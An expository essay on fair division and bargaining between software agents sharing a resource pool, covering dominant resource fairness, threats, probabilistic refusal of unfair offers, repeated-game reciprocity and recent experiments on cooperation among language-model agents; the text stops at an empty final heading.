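The easiest way to give software agents a justified starting point is to assign each a share. Computer scientists have studied how to do this for computer clusters with many users. The simplest rule divides the resource equally, so that each of *n* users gets 1/*n*. *Max-min fairness* extends this rule to users who want less than their share. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives the example of three users, one of whom wants only 20 percent, so the other two get 40 percent each. An operator can also weight users by importance, so that a user with twice the weight gets twice the share.

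Most programs need several resources at once, which makes an equal division wasteful. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs one processor and four gigabytes, and each of agent B's needs three processors and one gigabyte. If each agent gets half of everything, A has enough memory for 2.25 tasks and B has enough processors for 1.5. Under *dominant resource fairness*, the operator equalizes the largest fraction that each agent holds of any one resource. A then runs three tasks with two thirds of the memory, and B runs two tasks with two thirds of the processors.

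Ghodsi and colleagues (2011), who introduced the method, proved that no user would be better off under an equal division of the resources. They also showed that users can't increase their allocation by lying about what they need. The first result makes equal division a guaranteed minimum, much as the non-agreement outcome is a minimum for voluntary deals.

In the pool, the same guarantee gives A at least $60 and B at least $30. With side payments, the efficient deals that satisfy it range from (60, 60) to (90, 30). This range includes the deal that starts from the quotas, (75, 45), but not the one that starts from mutual grabbing, (55, 65). Guaranteeing equal shares is thus stricter than guaranteeing that nobody does worse than with no deal, but it still leaves $30 to divide.

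The starting point also depends on whether the shares are measured in hours or money. Giving both agents the same number of hours gives A twice as much money. If they should instead start with equal value in money, A gets four hours and B gets eight, worth $40 to each. The hours could also be divided in proportion to what each agent contributed. The last row of the table does this, assuming that A's owner paid two thirds of the cost of the machines.

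| Starting shares | Hours (A, B) | Baseline payoffs (A, B) | A pays B | Final payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | (6, 6) | (60, 30) | 45 | (75, 45) |
| Equal money value | (4, 8) | (40, 40) | 60 | (60, 60) |
| In proportion to payment | (8, 4) | (80, 20) | 30 | (90, 30) |

Each row needs different information. For equal hours, the operator only has to count, but it must assume that both agents have the same claim to the pool. That assumption would be natural for two employees of one company, but less so for two companies if one of them bought most of the machines.

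To give the agents equal value, the operator also needs to know what an hour is worth to each of them, and they may lie. Suppose the agents can trade only hours, and B claims that an hour is worth $4 to it when the true value is $5. The operator compensates by giving B about 8.6 hours, which are worth about $43 to B instead of the $40 it would get by telling the truth. Ghodsi and colleagues proved a guarantee against lying, but it covers what a task needs, such as processors and memory, and not what the task is worth.

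Proportional shares require a measure of contribution. Payments are easy to measure, but the owners might also count maintenance, data, or the customers each brings in, and each owner will tend to favour the measure that makes its own contribution look large. The weights in a cluster have the same weakness, since the software applies whatever weights it is given, whether or not they are deserved.

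### Boundaries as protected fallbacks

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) points out that standard bargaining formulas assume a fixed disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail, but one side can often change it for the other. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, for example, the other side might call the police instead of just going home. The disagreement point is fixed only if something protects it from the negotiation, as a home does for many people.

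Critch proposes that the *boundaries* of living systems can provide this protection. By a boundary he means a layer that separates a system from its surroundings and whose location isn't entirely a matter of that system's own judgement. His examples include a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. To find the disagreement point, he would ask up to three questions:

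1. Does a strong physical boundary already separate the agents?
2. If not, does a social convention protect the boundary?
3. If not, would the agents have decided behind a veil of ignorance to respect each other's boundaries?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, each agent can fall back on whatever it can do with the resources inside its own boundary. Critch presents this as a research idea, without a formula or a proof.

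The idea works well for A's files. If access controls keep B out, B can't delete the files, so deletion can't affect the baseline. If the controls are weak but people generally accept that agents shouldn't delete each other's data, the second question still excludes deletion from the baseline. Unlike the coco value, this baseline doesn't change when B discovers a flaw in A's security.

In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that failed talks might lead to a series of further bargains. Each time talks broke down, the conflict would escalate, and the agents would bargain again from tighter and less comfortable boundaries. For instance, B might first threaten to take A's hours and only later threaten to attack its files. Each stage would then have its own disagreement point, and an agent willing to escalate could still influence the terms.

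The twelve hours aren't inside either agent's boundary. If the scheduler reserves six hours for each agent and blocks any attempt to take more, it creates a boundary with a baseline of (60, 30). But the operator had to choose six, and a scheduler that reserved four hours for A and eight for B would create an equally strong boundary. According to an article on Mises Wire, Buchanan denied that rights have objective boundaries and thought the only test was whether people's attitudes reveal agreement on where one person's rights end. He accepted that much of social life works without formal rules. That fits Critch's second question, but it means that a boundary set by convention is only as clear as the convention.

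The veil of ignorance helps with part of this problem. Agents who had an even chance of being A or B would get $45 on average from respecting the quotas and $15 from a scramble, so they would agree to respect some division of the pool. With side payments, however, they would get $60 on average from every efficient deal, whether (75, 45), (60, 60) or (90, 30). Only a risk-averse agent would have a reason to prefer (60, 60), and it could reach that deal from any baseline that gave both agents the same payoff, such as (40, 40).

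## Turning down unfair offers

Suppose A considers the quota deal, (75, 45), fair. B measures its gains from mutual grabbing and demands $65, which would leave A with $55. If they fail to agree, the pool closes and they get (20, 10), so A would be $35 better off accepting. But if B can predict that A will accept, it can demand $95 instead. If A refuses everything below $75, the agents lose the whole surplus of $90 whenever they disagree even slightly about what is fair.

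### The ultimatum game

Economists study a simple version of this problem called the *ultimatum game*. A *proposer* offers a division of a sum such as $10. If the *responder* accepts, both get their shares. If it refuses, both get nothing. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) gives the standard prediction that if both players care only about their own money, and both know this, the responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest one.

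In a 2004 meta-analysis of 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that proposers offer 40 percent of the money on average and responders reject 16 percent of offers. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders reject offers of 20 percent or less. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade from 2,000 classroom experiments* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that responders accept equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

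The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), cites acceptance rates of 96 percent for offers of $5 out of $10, 79 percent for $4 and 45 percent for $3. Against these responders, a proposer would earn an average of $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3, so the even split earns the most. Responders who scored high on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 about 92 percent of the time. Offering them $4 would earn the proposer an average of $5.52, more than an even split could.

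Researchers disagree about why people refuse. In the model of Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, a player rejects positive offers only if it has some spite, meaning it dislikes the other player getting more. Moral concern alone never leads to rejection, but it can make a spiteful player more demanding. A software agent needs neither motive to refuse, because a known policy of refusing changes what others offer.

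But that reason doesn't support a fair split in particular. Yudkowsky points out that a responder whose policy is visible in advance could just as well insist on $9, and a proposer who can't change that policy would do best to offer $9. The proposer could also commit first to offering $1. Some other reason is needed to choose a division such as $5 each, which Yudkowsky's rule takes as given.

### A series of worse deals

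Yudkowsky first proposed the rule in a 2013 forum post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent may accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side also gets less than it would have from the deal the agent considers fair. The other side then gains nothing by exaggerating what it deserves.

In the original form of the rule, each agent prepares a list that starts with the outcome it considers fair. Each later entry is worse for both agents, but the list's author loses more. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the author's payoff first. The agents take the best deal that is on both lists, or fall back on non-agreement if there is none.

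In the pool, A might let B's payoff fall by $1 for every $5 that A gives up, and B might do the same in reverse.

| Step | A's list (A, B) | B's list (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (75, 45) | (55, 65) |
| 2 | (70, 44) | (54, 60) |
| 3 | (65, 43) | (53, 55) |
| 4 | (60, 42) | (52, 50) |
| 5 | (55, 41) | (51, 45) |
| 6 | (50, 40) | (50, 40) |

The lists meet at (50, 40). To carry out this deal, A uses nine hours, pays B $40 and leaves three hours idle. This wastes $30, but both agents do much better than (20, 10). B also gets $5 less than if it had accepted A's idea of fairness, and A gets $5 less than if it had accepted B's. If B had started from a more extreme claim of (45, 75), with the same $1 for every $5, the lists would have met at (37.5, 37.5), and the exaggeration would have cost B another $2.50.

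In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested dropping the penalties. Each agent would then get exactly what the *other* considers its fair share, here (55, 45), which is better for both than (50, 40) and leaves only two hours idle. But B would then get $45 whatever it said about A's share. It could announce that A deserves only $45, and A would lose $10 while B lost nothing. Another commenter noted that this lets each agent punish the other without losing anything itself, and that even a tiny penalty would remove that power.

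Some waste seems unavoidable. Yudkowsky says he proposed the rule in response to Armstrong's proof that any bargaining solution that stays on the Pareto frontier gives agents some reason to lie about their preferences.

### Refusing at random

An agent can also do without a list and refuse unfair offers some of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post, quotes an example from one of Yudkowsky's novels in which a proposer and a responder have 12 units to divide. If the responder considers six each fair and the proposer demands seven, the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7. The proposer then gets slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 units on average, so it would have done better to offer the equal split. If the proposer demands eight, the responder accepts with a probability a little further below 6/8 than it was below 6/7, so that the proposer gets less on average from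 larger demands.

These fractions assume that both sides get nothing without a deal. For the general case, let *F* be the proposer's payoff from the division that the responder considers fair, *o* the payoff it demands, and *d* its payoff if there is no agreement. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the demand brings the proposer *po* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average. The rule requires this to be less than *F*, which gives

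*p* < (*F* − *d*)/(*o* − *d*).

With *F* = 6, *o* = 7 and *d* = 2, the limit is 4/5. A responder that overlooked the two units the proposer gets without a deal, and accepted with probability 6/7, would give the proposer about 6.29 on average, which is more than the fair payoff of 6. A commenter on the 2013 post worked through a similar case with a fair payoff of 12, a demand of 13 and a non-agreement payoff of 8. Accepting 80 percent of the time gives the other agent exactly 12 on average, which makes it indifferent between the two offers, so the probability has to be slightly lower to discourage the demand.

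In the pool, B demands 65, A thinks 45 is B's fair share, and B gets 10 if the talks fail. To keep B from gaining by asking for more, A should accept with a probability below 35/55, or about 0.64. If the pool stayed open and both agents grabbed what they could after failed talks, B would get 20 and the limit would drop to 25/45, or about 0.56. A therefore needs a correct estimate of what happens without a deal to defend the equal quotas, even though it may have chosen them precisely to keep that outcome out of its idea of fairness.

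### What honest disagreement costs

The rule treats an honest mistake and an attempt at exploitation alike, so the responder doesn't have to guess the proposer's motives, but honest agents lose out. The table shows how much they lose when dividing 12 units if the responder considers six each fair and accepts at the limit. In all columns except the last, both sides get nothing without a deal.

| Demand | Highest acceptance probability | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss | Highest probability if *d* = 2 |
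|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 86% | 6 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 80% |
| 8 | 75% | 6 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 9 | 67% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 57% |

At a 7 to 5 split, about one deal in seven fails, and the agents lose about 1.7 of the 12 units on average, more than the single unit they disagree about. The same happens in the pool, where a 36 percent chance of losing the $90 surplus costs about $33, although the two ideas of fairness are only $20 apart. When A refuses, both agents lose their gains, so A has to give up a good part of its own to make B's demand unprofitable.

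Still, A gets about $42 on average, compared with $20 if it always refused. Little is lost under the random rule when agents disagree only slightly about what is fair. If one agent thinks $5 out of $10 is fair and the other offers $4.99, refusing would lose the whole $10, but under the random rule the first agent accepts about 998 such offers in 1,000.

### What the rule requires

When the random draw comes up "refuse", A would get $20 by following the rule but $55 by accepting the offer anyway. Rubinstein's subgame-perfect equilibrium would therefore rule out the refusal as an empty threat. So A needs a way to bind itself to the rule, and B needs a way to check that the draw was random.

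*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author tried something similar at work. Before a performance review, he told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but would stay with 90 percent probability after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one, and 50 percent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die without his boss watching, and stayed. He had offered to commit to a number in advance by publishing a *hash*, a digital fingerprint that would later reveal any change, but the company thought this unnecessary. The anecdote is weak evidence about whether the policy raised his rating. He ran a risk analytics team, and a commenter warned that colleagues elsewhere might see the same announcement as a nasty trick.

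Software agents could handle the draw more reliably. If A publishes the hash of a secret number and B then names its own number, the two numbers together can determine the result, and neither agent can rig it. The refusal must also be final. If B can repeat its demand after a refusal and A draws again, B's average payoff rises from $45 to about $58.

B might also take the same demand to someone else. Yudkowsky warned in a 2013 post that a worse deal doesn't deter the other side if it can get the same offer again elsewhere. Suppose B could go to a second, identical pool partner that uses A's rule. B's fallback after A's refusal would then be worth about $45, as much as the fair deal, so any chance that A accepts would make the demand profitable. When A is unsure of B's alternatives, it should use the highest plausible value of *d*, because the limit falls as *d* rises.

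A must also settle on its fair point before it hears B's demand. If A always moved halfway towards B's figure, B could raise its "fair" share from $45 to $55 by demanding $65, or to $65 by demanding $85. Commenters on the 2013 post debated whether agents that revise their idea of fairness can always be exploited. One replied that it depends on how they revise it, since an agent could change its standard only when doing so doesn't reward the other side for its claims.

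A also can't improve its position by publishing a greedier rule. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share it receives. The proposer's best offer is then two thirds of the $10, but the responder would accept it only 44 percent of the time and get $2.96 on average, less than the $5 from an equal split.

The limit also depends on the proposer knowing whom it is facing. Yudkowsky considers a population that includes "doves", who accept almost anything. If most responders accept $3 out of $10 with 70 percent probability, the offer earns the proposer $4.90 on average, slightly less than an equal split. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove who accepts it 90 percent of the time, the offer earns more than an equal split. The others would have to refuse more often to make up for the doves, which may be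 one reason people punish low offers more harshly than the rule recommends.

### Giving in to threats some of the time

The same calculation applies to threats. Suppose the pool stays open, A considers (55, 65) fair, and B demands $85, threatening to grab hours and delete $40 worth of A's files if A refuses. If deletion costs B nothing, B gets $20 when A refuses, and A can give in with a probability of up to 45/65, or 69 percent, without making the threat worthwhile. If deletion costs B $10, B gets only $10 when A refuses, and the limit rises to 55/75, or 73 percent. The limit is higher when B would lose more by carrying out its threat.

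This policy is gentler than never giving in, which matters most when a conflict would be disastrous. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, the threatening driver values a crash at -100, a fair outcome at 2, and going straight past a swerving opponent at 5. The other driver can then swerve 97 percent of the time without making the threat profitable, but the remaining 3 percent of cases end in a crash. With the $10 deletion, A loses its files at least 27 percent of the time when B threatens, and B may not have expected A to refuse. If A has no idea what the threat would cost B, it can't calculate any probability above zero at which giving in is safe.

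A's own policy also looks much like a threat. A announces that it may give up $35 of its own money to deprive B of $55, and one commenter on the 2013 post called such punishment "pure blackmail". If B considered $65 its fair share, it could use the same formula to refuse A's offer of $45. Whether a refusal is resistance or extortion depends on whose fair point is right, which the formula doesn't determine.

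An agent could also try to look like something that doesn't respond to incentives. Yudkowsky says one shouldn't refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since refusing won't change the yield. But if someone probably designed a robot to reject every offer below $9 out of $10, one should offer it $9 no more than 55 percent of the time. Otherwise, people would build such robots. B's owner might send a program with no authority to lower its price, and A would have to judge whether this was a real limitation or a bargaining tactic.

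### When the other agent doesn't respond

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) raises a more basic objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A's policy protects it only if B adopts a compatible policy or adjusts its demand to A's, and he sees no reason to be confident that B will do either. A avoids adjusting its policy to B's so that it can't be exploited, and B may do the same.

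Suppose B has to commit before it learns anything about A, and believes that 80 percent of agents in A's position would accept $55. Demanding $65 then earns B an average of $54, more than the $45 it would get from a fair offer. If A turns out to use Yudkowsky's rule, B gets slightly less than $45, but it has already made the demand. A gets about $42 instead of the $55 it would have had by accepting. Giving up this $13 is worthwhile only if A's policy influences other agents, or would have influenced B had B been able to see it.

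The list of worse deals has a related weakness. B may refuse to use the procedure if it expects A to back down without it. DiGiovanni adds that once both have agreed to the procedure, A no longer has to fear a harmful breakdown and might open with a more aggressive claim. A could promise not to, but to check this B would have to know what A would have claimed if B had not agreed to the procedure, which is harder than checking an ordinary promise.

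A commenter replied that B might read A's code and see that A will refuse high demands, or might expect most agents to accept only roughly fair ones. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities matter, but answered that A could also read B's code, see that B will never lower its demand, and conclude that A should adjust instead. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he argues that some agents may still find an aggressive demand worth the risk, and that A can't rule this out by adopting a fair policy.

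## Reciprocity and the gain from defecting

An agent that meets a stranger once may commit to an aggressive demand before it learns how the stranger responds. If A and B share the pool every day, each can see how the other responds and adjust. They can also keep agreements that nobody enforces, because an agent that breaks one loses the other's future cooperation.

This calculation includes two payoffs from defecting, the temptation payoff on the day an agent breaks the arrangement and the punishment payoff on each later day. Suppose both agents play *grim trigger*, which means they keep to their quotas until one of them grabs, and from then on both grab forever. If A grabs, it earns $90 instead of $60 that day, but $10 instead of $60 on every later day.

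The discount factor δ from Rubinstein's model now applies to each day that passes, and it also covers the risk that the pool closes before tomorrow. A keeps its quota if

60/(1 − δ) ≥ 90 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of cooperating forever, and the right side is the value of grabbing for one day and being punished every day after. For A, the condition holds if δ is at least (90 − 60)/(90 − 10) = 0.375. For B, the same calculation gives (50 − 30)/(50 − 20) = 0.667. B gains less than A from a day of grabbing, but the scramble also costs it less, $10 a day compared with $50 for A.

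### When A pays

The deals with side payments create a different temptation. A uses all twelve hours, earns $120 and pays B at the end of the day. B has no reason to break the deal, because it would get $20 from grabbing and lose the payment. But A could keep the whole $120 and accept the scramble from the next day on. In the deal (75, 45), A will pay B the $45 if δ is at least 45/110, or about 0.41.

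If A pays in the morning instead, B is the one tempted to defect, because it can take the money and grab anyway. The agents can also split the payment so that A holds back $20 until the evening. B then gains nothing by grabbing, because it would earn $20 and lose the $20 held back. The table gives the lowest δ at which the tempted agent keeps each deal.

| Deal | A pays B | A, if it pays in the evening | B, if A pays in the morning | A, if it pays only the last $20 in the evening |
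|---|---|---|---|---|
| (75, 45) | $45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| (65, 55) | $55 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| (55, 65) | $65 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With payment in the evening, an A with a δ of 0.45 would keep the deal based on quotas and break the other two. If the payment is split, any A with a δ of at least 0.31 would keep all three deals, so this is a reason to improve the payment schedule rather than to choose the quotas.

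### Why many divisions can last

The *folk theorem* generalises this result. If the players are patient enough and don't know which round will be the last, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it would get under punishment. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) proves a version in which the punishment is a return to an equilibrium of the single round, such as mutual grabbing. In other versions, the players can hold a defector to the lowest payoff they can force on it. The two punishments are equivalent in the pool, because neither agent can push the other below its payoff from mutual grabbing, (10, 20).

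With side payments, patient agents can therefore sustain any efficient deal between (10, 110) and (100, 20). This range includes all three deals in the table, but also (20, 100), which nobody has proposed as fair. Wasteful arrangements can last too. If each agent expects the other to grab every day, grabbing is the best response, and Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium in the repeated game. Reciprocity can enforce a norm once the agents have one, but it doesn't determine which norm they adopt.

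The punishment payoff sets a floor on what each agent gets here, as the non-agreement outcome does in a voluntary deal, and an agent that can punish more harshly can lower the other's floor. If B can delete $40 worth of A's files at no cost to itself, it can hold A to −$30. The agents could then sustain a deal that leaves A with less than the $10 it would get from an ordinary scramble.

A known last day undermines reciprocity. If the pool will close after ten days, neither agent has anything to lose by grabbing on the tenth. Since both will grab then anyway, they have no reason to hold back on the ninth, and so on back to the first day. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* for a game in which players take turns helping one another. Software agents with a fixed contract period face the same problem unless something outside the game gives them a reason to cooperate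 on the last day.

### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

Grim trigger's punishment never ends, even if the first defection was an accident. *Tit-for-tat* is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous after doing very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Tit-for-tat does less well in the pool. If A grabs against a tit-for-tat partner, it gains $30 and then loses $60 the next day, when B grabs and A keeps its quota. This deters A if δ is at least 0.5. If B grabs, it gains $20 and loses $20 a day later. Tit-for-tat never quite deters B, because B gives slightly less weight to the later day.

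Mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose both agents use tit-for-tat and B grabs once because of a software fault. The next day, A copies the grab and B copies A's earlier restraint, and they swap roles each day after that. The payoffs alternate between (0, 50) and (90, 10), which average (45, 30). This costs A an average of $15 a day and B nothing, so B has little reason to end the cycle. If both agents make occasional mistakes at the same rate, they spend a quarter of their days in each of the four possible outcomes in the long run, however rare the mistakes are, and the average payoffs fall to (40, 27.5).

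The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. In the standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 3 points if both cooperate, 5 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. A player who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 when the partner retaliates, so the partner can forgive up to one defection in three without making defection profitable for a patient player.

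A has no such room with B, which breaks even when A never forgives. A could instead respond to a violation by grabbing for two days, and return to cooperating once B has kept its quota on both. B will go along with this if δ is at least 0.71, only slightly more than grim trigger requires, and a mistake leads to only two days of punishment. But A earns $90 on each day of punishment, so it would profit from falsely accusing B of grabbing.

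Defection is harder to identify outside simple games. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) adapted tit-for-tat to agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In their approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for acting selfishly. During play, it keeps a running total of its estimates of how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total passes a threshold, the agent acts selfishly until the partner has lost more than it gained, and then cooperates again. In the pool, such an agent could treat half an hour over the quota as a small violation and a full grab as a large one.

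The cooperative policy in this method maximises the players' total payoff. If the agents can trade only hours, that policy gives A all twelve, and B counts as defecting whenever it uses an hour. The designer has therefore chosen the norm before the agents meet, although later, norm-adaptive versions accept more than one norm. If A enforces equal hours and B enforces something else, each will treat the other's retaliation as a new defection.

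### Rewarding cooperation and keeping most of the gain

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix the relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An *extortionate strategy* uses this to make the player's own gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other's.

B can do this in the pool if both agents choose only between keeping their quotas and grabbing. It starts by grabbing and then follows three rules:

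- After a day on which both kept their quotas, B keeps its quota with a probability of 44 percent.
- After a day on which only B grabbed, B keeps its quota with a probability of 24 percent.
- After a day on which A grabbed, B grabs.

If A always keeps its quota, B keeps its own on 30 percent of days, and A averages $18 a day while B averages $44. Compared with mutual grabbing, A gains $8 a day and B gains $24. B's gain is also three times A's under any other policy A adopts, and no policy gains A more than $8 a day in the long run. If A always grabs, both gains are zero. So B rewards A for cooperating but keeps three quarters of the total gain. B's policy also wastes $28 a day, because the two agents together earn $62 instead of the $90 they would earn if both always kept their quotas.

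Like the earlier deal (55, 65), B's strategy takes mutual defection as the baseline, but it doesn't split the surplus equally. A faces the same choice as a responder who gets a low offer. Grabbing in return costs A $8 a day and B $24, which makes sense if B might change its strategy. If B is a fixed program, A loses the $8 and gains nothing.

### Can language models recognise extortion?

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open-weight models against extortionate and generous partners in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Three were *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four partners, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The partners' strategies came from an experiment with people by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014). Against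 a model that always cooperates, the strong extortioner takes three quarters of the joint gain over mutual defection and the mild one takes three fifths. The generous partners keep cooperating as long as the model does, and bear the larger share of the loss if cooperation breaks down.

The first column of results gives a model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The second column shows how much less often the model cooperated after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

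| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Llama cooperated more with the extortioners than with the generous partners. It also cooperated more after being exploited. Qwen3 and DeepSeek distinguished between the partners much better, but against extortioners the reasoning models usually ended up near mutual defection.

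A model can score high on this test without playing well, because the extortioners never changed their strategy. Always cooperating with the strong extortioner would have earned a model about 1.9 points a round, compared with 1 point for always defecting. Retaliation could have helped only against a partner able to learn from it. The models had no information showing that their partners couldn't learn, so the test is a better measure of how readily they retaliate than of how well they earn points.

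Jung and colleagues attribute much of the reasoning models' defection to short-sightedness. In the written reasoning they reproduce, Qwen3 estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate, then calculated that defecting would earn more in that single round, without considering how its choice would affect the partner's later moves. When they added a reminder that maximising the immediate payoff may not give the highest total score, Qwen3's difference between partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80. The reminder did not help Llama. Because one sentence could correct Qwen3's failure, it looks more like a habit than an inability, although models with 7 to 12 billion parameters are weak evidence about much larger ones.

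### Repetition compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested which mechanisms help stronger models cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other social dilemmas, and were told to maximise their own points. The researchers ran each combination of models, game and mechanism three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions.

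With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80 percent after each round. With reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In one variant, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. The remaining two mechanisms can work in a single round:

- A *mediator* acts for the players that delegate to it, according to a plan that everyone can read. In the pool, it could keep both quotas if both agents delegate, and grab on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A then gets $60 by delegating too and $10 by grabbing.
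- A *contract* attaches payments to actions. If an agent that grabs alone must pay the other $35, each agent does better to keep its quota whatever the other does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others. This calculation was not possible for reputation.

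| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly always. In theory, every mechanism in the table can sustain full cooperation, so the wide differences between them come from how the models played. Contracts probably did best because they need only one good proposal, which the other players just have to recognise and accept. Under repetition, each player has to work out a strategy and guess its partner's. The high figures for repetition after selection are encouraging, but they come from a population that has lost most of its weaker players. The middle column is more relevant to an agent that deals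 with whatever partners turn up.

Repetition worked about equally well with continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This is consistent with the patience thresholds, since all three values are above 0.5, the threshold under grim trigger for the payoffs in this version of the prisoner's dilemma. The reputation results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Cooperation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, and the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

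### Gossip about strangers

Cooperation among strangers depends on *indirect reciprocity*, where an agent helps those who have helped others. Zhu and colleagues studied it in a donation game. One player can pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. In its next round, that player becomes the recipient and is paired with someone else, and no pair meets twice. Cooperation can last if δ is at least the cost divided by the benefit, because a donor pays the cost now to receive the benefit one round later. If helping costs $5 and is worth $20 to the recipient, the threshold is 0.25. The next donor must also be able to learn whether the player helped.

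After each donation or refusal in this experiment, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without this gossip, the four models classed as reasoning models never cooperated in the open-ended game, as the theory predicts for self-interested players. With it, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode cooperated 100 percent of the time, o4-mini 98 percent, Kimi-K2 73 percent and Qwen3-235B 69 percent. These are averages over only five runs, and some varied widely.

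The reasoning models also generally cooperated more as patience (δ) rose, and they hardly cooperated at all when the number of rounds was fixed. Some of the chat models cooperated in the fixed-length game anyway. GPT-4o mini cooperated 36 percent of the time even in the open-ended game without gossip, where nobody could reward it for cooperating. Cooperating without a prospect of reward benefits a model's partners but also makes the model easy to exploit.

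Gossip helped much more than the reputation records in *CoopEval* did. The games and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the messages may help because they contain a judgement as well as a fact. A record of who defected is of little use to agents that haven't agreed how to respond to it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents shared a convention about which number was good. Even with the convention, several models did worse than with full messages.

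Lying did limited damage when the researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. Most models compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping the pair, so they still earned more than the attackers.

### How groups settle on a norm

Cooperation was an obvious norm for the agents to aim for in these experiments, but the right norm is less obvious in simulations of shared resources. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents harvest a stock that regrows, without telling them how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents could punish one another at a cost to themselves, learn from more successful peers, and propose and vote on a rule for the group. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds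 had passed.

Groups lasted 16 rounds on average with neither voting nor learning from peers, 18 with learning alone, and 27 with voting alone. Voting alone worked especially well for groups that started with selfish attitudes, which lasted 38 rounds. Learning from successful peers can backfire in such groups, because the agent that has just taken too much looks successful. A rule that the agents have stated and voted on gives them an alternative to copying whichever agent did best most recently.

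The agents did not always vote for good rules. When the stock regrew quickly, some groups that started with altruistic attitudes harvested so little that their members starved. In the same conditions, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached round 50 by cautiously raising their harvest, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agents kept to more conservative rules and lasted about 30 rounds.

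Stable behaviour also doesn't prove that a group has a norm, since its members may only be copying each other. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) therefore asked agents privately after each round what they thought others typically contributed and what contribution was acceptable. Twelve agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. Each could contribute up to 10 units per round, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member of the group, so contributing increased the group's total but left the contributor with less. The experiment used four small models and ran each condition ten times.

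Asking these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model, and was the only change that helped all four models. The agents saw their earlier answers before their next decision, so the questions were partly an intervention. The agents' views of what was typical converged more closely than their views of what was acceptable.

### Enforcement as a weapon

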